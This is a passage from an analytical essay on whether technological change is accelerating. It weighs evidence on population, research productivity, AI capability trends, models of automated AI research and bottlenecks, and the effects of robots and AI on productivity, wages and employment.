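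Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that a larger population cooperates better, that cooperation raises living standards, and that higher living standards increase the surplus of births over deaths. The first two steps may well have continued to hold after 1960, but the third did not. They had suggested that governments might need a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to keep families to just above two children. In most countries, family size fell towards that level without such a mechanism.

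Population stopped following a hyperbola because greater wealth no longer led to more births, so the change does not prove that technology has slowed down. But fewer births eventually mean fewer potential inventors, which removes one cause of acceleration. Modis goes further, claiming that a decline in population growth lowers the rate of innovation about 25 years later. His evidence is that the two curves have similar shapes, which he agrees does not prove that one causes the other.

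### Research that needs more and more people

The best evidence against continuing acceleration compares the results of research with the effort behind them. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), divided growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means how much growth each researcher produces. Bloom and colleagues found that it was falling sharply across US industries, products and firms while the number of researchers rose. Their main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A global decline in research productivity?*, applied the same method to firms in China and Germany and found declines there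 too.

Research productivity can fall without slowing progress. If it halves while the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate stays the same. Chip density, for example, kept growing exponentially for decades. But for the growth rate to rise, research effort has to increase faster than productivity falls. Bloom and colleagues support Huebner's impression that inventing is getting harder, and their data are better because they count researchers instead of everyone alive.

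Their method divides an industry's growth by the number of its own researchers, so it misses the benefits that research in one industry can have for others. The results for the whole economy partly avoid this problem, but they depend on how well statisticians measure the value of new and better products.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early statistical signs that computing might be about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. This could happen only if computers and software could easily replace other inputs. Otherwise, the parts of the economy that computers could not speed up would hold back the rest, however cheap computing became. If replacement were easy, productivity growth should be rising, and a growing share of income should be going to the owners of capital instead of to workers.

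The results were mixed but mostly negative. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory predicts, but productivity growth had not accelerated. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the spread of generative AI, so they cannot rule out a later acceleration, but they show that half a century of extremely rapid progress in computing did not put the wider economy on a J-curve.

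### The record of AI

AI has improved quickly enough to revive the argument, but the record is short. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR used a larger set of tasks to update its earlier estimate that AI time horizons double every seven months. The new doubling times were 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

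These three doubling times come from overlapping periods in one series, so the fast recent results lower all of them. A single change of pace around 2024 could therefore look like a steady acceleration. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Doubling times have not kept falling in later estimates. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months. Progress has been much faster since 2024 than before, but there is no good evidence that doubling times are still getting shorter.

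METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it evaluated in March 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. When a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, the test cannot distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 100-hour one. The series may therefore miss a further acceleration or a slowdown after early 2026.

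More recent values come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later update, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to that pace. The top score has therefore followed two straight lines, with a steeper slope from 2024.

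A straight line on this index, like one in Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. Both measures show one clear increase in speed, followed by about two years at a fairly constant pace. Neither yet shows doubling times that keep getting shorter.

The following table sets out the shape of each record and how much confidence the evidence deserves.

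| Measure | Period | Shape | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1900–2000 | Faster than exponential | Fairly high |
| Computing per dollar | Since 2000 | Roughly exponential, with a longer doubling time than in the late 1990s | Moderate |
| Major milestones | Prehistory to 2023 | Gaps shrink, but the choice of events may cause this | Low |
| Important innovations per head | 1453–2003 | Rise to 1873, then decline | Low to moderate |
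| World population | Before about 1960 | Faster than exponential overall | Moderate, but low for ancient times |
| World population | Since the 1960s | Falling percentage growth | Very high |
| World output | Prehistory to the twentieth century | Large acceleration, either smooth or in jumps | High for the acceleration, low for its exact shape |
| Research productivity | Recent decades | Decline | Fairly high |
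| AI time horizons | 2019 to early 2026 | Exponential, with a faster pace from about 2024 | Moderate up to 16 hours, very low beyond |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to September 2026 | Two straight lines, steeper from 2024 | Moderate |

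## Does automating research make the curve steeper?

Automating research can speed up technological change, but that change may not keep accelerating. Discoveries tend to get harder as people use up the easy ones, so the result depends on whether better tools speed up research by more than the rising difficulty slows it down. The clearest current example is AI development, where companies give AI systems a growing share of the work of building better AI. Rough estimates suggest that this feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, although it appears to be getting stronger.

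### How the feedback works

The feedback that Kurzweil described, from better tools to faster improvement, becomes more direct when the tools also do some of the research. In an AI company, the loop has four steps:

1. An AI system helps researchers to write code, run experiments and analyse the results.
2. This work yields better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computing power.
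3. The company uses these algorithms to train a new system.
4. The new system takes on more of the research, or does it better, and the loop starts again.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible end point, "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and does not consider it inevitable.

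*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, which is whether AI progress would speed up even if the amounts of human labour and computing power stayed the same. It calls this "self-sustaining acceleration". A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find. Acceleration could also begin while people still did part of the work.

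They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its idea equation is:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system of a given capability. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, but λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much past discoveries help researchers make new ones, and it is negative if past discoveries make new ones harder.

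Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ·R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless research effort also rises. This would explain why the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied needed more and more researchers to keep the same pace.

With human researchers, long-run growth depends on how fast their number rises. If it rises by n per cent a year, the top and bottom of the fraction eventually grow equally fast, and the growth rate settles at λ·n/(1 − φ) per cent. Doubling the number of researchers once would speed up progress for a while, but the growth rate would then gradually return to the same level.

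Automation removes this dependence on the number of people. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to A, because each improvement in AI adds equally to the research that AI can do. The equation then becomes:

dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

This is the growth equation that describes exponential and hyperbolic curves, with b = λ + φ − 1. The percentage growth rate rises only if λ + φ > 1. When φ is below 1, this condition is the same as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. Economists call λ/(1 − φ) the return to research, which is the long-run percentage improvement in technology for each 1% increase in research effort.

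### Slowing and accelerating growth

Two examples show how much depends on the exponents. In both, λ = 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes one year. The table also includes the borderline case between them.

| | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Return to research | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Length of the first doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Length of the sixth doubling | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
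| Time for ten doublings | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

With φ = 0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so growth slows even though AI does the research. With φ = 0.6, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, so growth is hyperbolic and all future doublings would fit into 7.7 years.

The feedback still makes a large difference in the slower case. Ten doublings take 20 years with it, but would take more than 400 if research effort stayed at its starting level. Automation can therefore make a curve much steeper without producing self-sustaining acceleration.

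Automation could also cause a sudden jump in growth. If a company gained ten times as much research effort overnight, its growth rate would immediately rise about fourfold (10^0.6). With φ = 0.2, the rate would then decline, but the company's progress would look explosive for a time.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares the strength of the feedback from AI improvements to further AI research with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. Speed alone is a poor guide to whether the number has passed 1, because in the model progress can be rapid below 1, and a company can pass 1 before anyone can see an acceleration.

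Cunningham and colleagues trace their approach to Aghion, Jones and Jones, who in 2017 worked out the conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined whether automated research could cause a "software intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement in AI driven by better software. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that past algorithmic progress has not been self-sustaining without additional feedback, which automated researchers would have to supply.

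### Bottlenecks

The examples above assume that research effort keeps pace with A. It won't if AI speeds up some research tasks while others continue at their old speed. Suppose that AI takes over tasks that make up 90% of research and does them s times as fast. Compared with a starting value of 1, research output is:

Y = (0.9·s^ρ + 0.1)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.9/s + 0.1). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it gives the speedup of a project whose steps are done one after another. If AI doubles the speed of 90 hours of work in a 100-hour project, the project takes 55 hours, so output rises about 1.8-fold. However fast AI gets, the other 10 hours remain, so output can rise at most tenfold.

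The next table gives the increase in output for other elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | 90% of tasks twice as fast | 90% of tasks ten times as fast | 90% of tasks unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 5.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.9-fold | 7.4-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 | 1.9-fold | 7.9-fold | No limit |

The elasticity hardly matters for a small speed-up but matters more than anything else for a very large one, so data from today's modest speed-ups will not show what it is.

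Bottlenecks can also end an acceleration that has already begun. In the faster example, λ and φ are both 0.6. If AI's speed at 90% of the tasks rises in proportion to A and the elasticity is 0.5, growth accelerates only until those tasks are done 4.5 times as fast as at the start. The growth rate peaks at just 13% above its initial level, then falls because the remaining 10% of tasks take up more and more of the time. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

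They expect such spurts because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already works at 50% efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency.

The bottleneck argument depends on the remaining 10% staying fixed, which is its weakness. If AI later took over half of it, the ceiling would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. A company could also move people to the slow steps. Even with a bottleneck, a fivefold increase in research output, as in the middle of the table, would be a drastic change for any industry.

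### Computing power and data

Even if AI could do everything a human researcher does, it would still have to test its ideas. Testing an AI training method means training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If each idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for computers to become available.

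They might instead choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. The σ in the formula measures how far such thinking can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

There is a second reason why progress might depend on computing power. Research by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Many new algorithms may therefore be of little use until a company has enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with this formula, in which C is capability and T is training computing power:

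C = min(A, T)·T

Better algorithms raise C only as long as A is below T. If the company stopped adding computing power, capability would stall at T², however good its algorithms became. But companies may have discovered algorithms that suit large training runs just because they were planning such runs. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that don't need more of it.

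Recent events at OpenAI suggest that computing power is scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) analysed reinforcement learning work and reports that new security restrictions in August cut the computing power allocated to the company's most advanced class of models by 59.2% within a week. Researchers soon found other uses for the chips, and a 17.2% increase for other models made up for about 85% of the reduction. If the chips had sat idle, that would have suggested that OpenAI was short of ideas or staff rather than computing power.

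Money can ease this shortage. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. This creates a second feedback loop alongside the one through research. It is slower, because companies have to build data centres, and it can meet political resistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. For now, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the bottleneck is not fixed.

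Data may be another limit. Some researchers believe that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Filtering out poor text probably helps only once, but AI systems could help create new training exercises as long as those remain useful.

### How much research AI does

In July 2025, experts at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed about what automated AI research would lead to. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers saw signs of full automation and rapid acceleration ahead, while others regarded AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Since then, two leading companies have published self-reported measurements of their research.

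In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of work under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

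By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but no area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The increase is striking, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% of work that AI leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research done one step at a time would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be smaller, because work that AI leads still takes time, or larger, because AI also speeds up the tasks on which it collaborates.

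OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. As recently as May, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. A researcher with mid-range agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices.

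eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure of 3.1 as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. One person can run several agents at once, and eight hours that an agent spends on a failed approach add as much to the total as eight hours spent on a successful one.

OpenAI's other results give a better idea of what the agents can do. Their success rates, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. Agents seem particularly good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers.

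The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. This comes closer to measuring research speed, but OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. The company expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' time.

Independent researchers have reservations about benchmark tests of AI systems, the usual alternative to company figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much automation happens in practice. They suggest tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Benchmark results are also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation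 problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

### How much faster research becomes

Measuring the effect on speed is harder than measuring the amount of work. The simplest approach is to count lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. However, developers can write more code without making more progress, and somebody has to check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law.

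Another approach is to ask people how much AI helps them. Staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks, said the model made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

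There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools made them less productive. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial does not describe current tools, but it is still a reason not to assume that a tool saves time because people use it constantly.

METR (2026) made a similar criticism in its review of the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. The bottleneck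 table shows that such an acceleration is quite possible.

METR published the most recent outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information but kept the right to redact anything not public. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Even METR, which saw the redacted evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

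These studies are mostly about how quickly research is carried out. Choosing what to investigate may remain a bottleneck for longer, but AI has improved at that too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people did 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and choosing a good next step within a project is easier than deciding which projects deserve years of work.

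### Is the feedback above the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough calculation. In their version of the model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort both appear to triple every year, so they set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the third number appears from past data to be about 6.5. The second number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

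To estimate the actual effect, they compared two models that are 16 points apart. The first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. For the second, Claude Opus 4.8, they used the fourfold gain reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56, well short of the threshold of 1. To reach that threshold, AI would have had to increase research effort more than tenfold over the same 16 points.

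The fourfold figure probably overstates the feedback. It is self-reported, and it refers to work that people do, which is only part of what research needs. If labour accounts for a third of research inputs, as one estimate of training costs suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 60%, or roughly 3% per point.

The threshold would be lower if algorithms improved faster than assumed. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than threefold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, but the 3% estimate would still be below it. It is therefore plausible but uncertain that acceleration has not begun.

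The share of research spending that goes on running AI systems also indicates how much they add to research, because a company that spends efficiently will spend more on the inputs that contribute most. By the paper's figures for the value of better models compared with more copies of them, this share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. It may not stay low, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

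An average since early 2025 also hides recent changes. One more point had almost no effect on research when AI could barely write a program, and its effect is probably larger now than it was a year ago. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI progress has shown no clear sign of speeding up so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at about the same pace since 2024, although Anthropic and OpenAI have handed much more research to AI in 2026. Automation may still have had an effect. If research is getting harder, AI may be supplying the extra effort needed to keep progress steady. Models are also released some time after the research that improves them, so the increase in automation since February may not have reached the index yet.

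Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. Participants in a METR study of August 2025 estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with a strong track record. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's estimate and those in the study could both be right, because a system could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

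According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks its trends are unlikely to turn out to be S-curves because it sees no flattening so far. That is weak evidence, since a ceiling is rarely visible in early data.

### Faster AI without faster change elsewhere

Faster AI research need not speed up the rest of technology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. The research loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm improved slowly.

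They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI learns fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in software, mathematics and games. It can try a faster algorithm thousands of times in a day, but a new drug has to go through years of trials. Progress in the faster fields might still spread to the slower ones. For instance, a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

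## Does more autonomy raise living standards?

Automation has made people much richer over the long run, but the gains have sometimes taken decades to reach workers' pay. The effect of more autonomous machines on living standards depends largely on who receives the savings and whether displaced workers find other work. AI has improved output in some jobs, but economists still dispute its effect on whole economies. Some benefits, such as safer roads, barely appear in income figures.

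### Atkinson's argument

In a three-sentence reply to Pew Research Center's 2006 survey, Rob Atkinson welcomed more autonomous agents and a steeper curve, and said automation "will help boost standards of living, freeing us from drudgery". He did not explain how, but he has since done so at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF).

The fullest version is in ITIF's *Robots, Automation, and Jobs* (2017). Its main argument has three steps:

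1. Better tools let people produce more per hour. Some replace workers, as automatic lifts replaced lift operators, and others make workers faster, as nail guns did for carpenters.
2. Companies automate only when it saves them money, and they pass the savings on to customers through lower prices.
3. Customers spend what they save on something else, which creates jobs in other parts of the economy.

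Atkinson accepts that an industry may lose jobs when it automates. Suppose a factory's output per hour rises by 25%, so each unit takes 20% less labour. If lower prices lead customers to buy 10% more, the factory needs 12% fewer hours of work, but if they buy 40% more, it needs 12% more hours.

Atkinson accuses people who fear mass unemployment of the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. In a statement to a US Senate forum, he noted that American productivity had risen about sevenfold since 1900, yet unemployment was no higher (Atkinson, 2023). He also mocked a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of US jobs were at risk from new technology. By his account, they put insurance underwriters at the greatest risk, but employment in that occupation grew by 16.4% between 2013 and the end of 2021.

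Atkinson does not believe that change is accelerating, however. After quoting a scientist who had said in the 1980s that it was, he added, "It was not and is not." A sevenfold rise since 1900 is about 1.6% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. His 2006 reply is best read as a wish for a steeper curve rather than a forecast of one.

### What faster growth would be worth

Atkinson (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, suggests that with luck AI might raise US productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to 3%. Compounded over 20 years, growth of 3% would raise output per hour by 81%, compared with 35% at 1.5%.

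The table compares this hoped-for rate with others. The historical averages up to 2025 and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projection come from *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb* by the economist Dean Baker. The 2.2% rate is an official figure for businesses outside farming and may not be strictly comparable with Baker's figures.

| Annual growth | Source of the rate | Increase over 20 years | Time to double |
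|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | United States, 2005–2025 | 29% | 54 years |
| 1.5% | CBO projection for the next decade | 35% | 47 years |
| 2.0% | United States in the 1990s | 49% | 35 years |
| 2.2% | US businesses since late 2019 | 55% | 32 years |
| 2.4% | United States, 1947–1973 | 61% | 29 years |
| 3.0% | Atkinson's hope for AI | 81% | 23 years |

Even growth of 3% a year would be far from explosive. Atkinson says it would take "some miracle" for AI to raise American income per head tenfold in fifty years, which would require growth of about 4.7% a year.

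### Robots and output per hour

Industrial robots are a good test of the first step in Atkinson's argument because economists have decades of data on them. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Productive industries might buy more robots, so the researchers also looked at how much of each industry's work was suitable for robots before robots became common. They estimated that greater use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or roughly 5% over 14 years.

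Graetz and Michaels also found that robots lowered prices, which supports the second step. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it shrank.

Other kinds of automation may achieve less. A company has a reason to automate even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. If a worker costs $100 a day and a machine costs $98, the company saves $2, the worker loses $100, and $98 goes to the people who make, own and maintain the machine. If the machine costs $20, the company saves $80, which it can pass on to customers or other workers. Companies automate to save money, as Atkinson says, but the saving may be tiny compared with the worker's loss.

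The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines like the $98 one "so-so" technologies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explains that Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to be similar, displacing many people without making the economy much more productive. They argue that technology leads to shared prosperity only under certain conditions, such as when workers can bargain for higher wages.

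### Robots and workers

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo tested how robots affect workers by comparing US local labour markets, 722 in all, whose industries were adopting many robots with those whose industries were not. To rule out purely American causes, they used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the national share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. These figures include the benefit to other areas of buying cheaper goods, and the losses in the affected areas were nearly twice as large.

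Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment, but they compared industries across countries, while Acemoglu and Restrepo compared places within the United States. An industry can become more productive while the towns where it used to employ people decline. Total US losses were also modest because the country added only about one robot per thousand workers in the period studied.

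German workers fared better. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost to robots. Many factory workers stayed with the same employer and took on different tasks. The same kind of machine can therefore affect workers differently, depending on how employers and institutions respond.

### Engels' pause

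Workers can wait decades to benefit from new technology, as British workers did during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen named this delay "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

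By these figures, wages rose about 2.5-fold over 120 years and output per worker about 2.8-fold. Atkinson's argument is therefore roughly right for the whole period, but someone who started work in 1780 would have been old or dead before wages caught up. Allen argues that wages lagged because the new machines required a lot of capital, which was scarce at first, so most of the gains went to its owners.

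The length of the pause depends on uncertain estimates of wages and prices. The economic historian Gregory Clark, for instance, found larger early gains for building workers. Wages are also an incomplete measure of living standards. Al-Eqtisadiah's *أي قدر نريد من نمو الإنتاجية المدفوع بالذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, an Arabic column about how much AI-driven growth a society should want, points out that people moved into crowded cities without clean water, where disease was rampant and factory work was dangerous. It argues that people today should still be glad that earlier generations did not stop industrialisation.

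### Productivity and pay in 2026

US productivity has recently grown faster than it did in the 2010s. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated on 5 November that output per hour outside farming had grown at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Growth over the whole year was 2.1%, also the headline figure in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

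The estimate of third-quarter economic growth may rise. On 25 November, the Commerce Department raised it from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

The faster growth since 2019 has left output per hour about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate, but it is unclear how much of this gain is due to AI. The period began three years before the release of ChatGPT. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) describes part of the recent growth as a recovery from the slump after the 2022 hiring surge. The data also keep changing. In early 2026, BLS (2026) revised the average since 2019 up from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had first estimated. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees a productivity take-off in such figures, while Torsten Slok, chief economist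 at the investment firm Apollo, sees no sign of AI in them.

Pay has grown more slowly than productivity. The Tribune reports that average hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, about half as much as output per hour. BLS (2026) reports that real hourly pay fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter.

A simple equation connects the two:

average hourly pay = output per hour × labour's share of output

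If labour's share is constant, pay grows as fast as productivity, but the share has been falling. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 54.1%, which Indeed Hiring Lab reported as the lowest since records began in 1947. By the third quarter it had fallen to 53.0%.

If productivity grew by the 3% a year that Atkinson hopes for, but labour's share fell from 53% to 39.5% over 20 years, average hourly pay would rise by 35%, the same as with 1.5% growth and a constant share. The whole benefit of doubling the growth rate would go to the owners of capital. Some workers own company shares, directly or through pensions, but ownership is far more concentrated than employment.

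AI did not start this decline. Using a different measure, Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that wages and benefits fell from about 58% of national income in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. It attributes the fall to globalisation, weaker unions and corporate consolidation, among other causes. *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018) argues that the rules of the economy are a bigger problem than the technology.

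Atkinson replies that competition stops employers from keeping all the savings. If it didn't, they would already be paying workers ten cents an hour. This is a good argument against the idea that workers will get nothing, but competition only pushes wages towards the value of what another worker would add, and a machine that does the same job can reduce that value. Even ITIF concedes that wages have risen less than they should have, because inequality has increased.

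### Has AI reduced employment?

The strongest evidence of job losses from AI concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by how much of the work AI could do. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. In their update of August 2026, the gap was 19%. But they did not find widespread displacement across the workforce.

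Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. They used a public survey with a much smaller sample than the payroll records. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which probably reduced hiring at technology companies.

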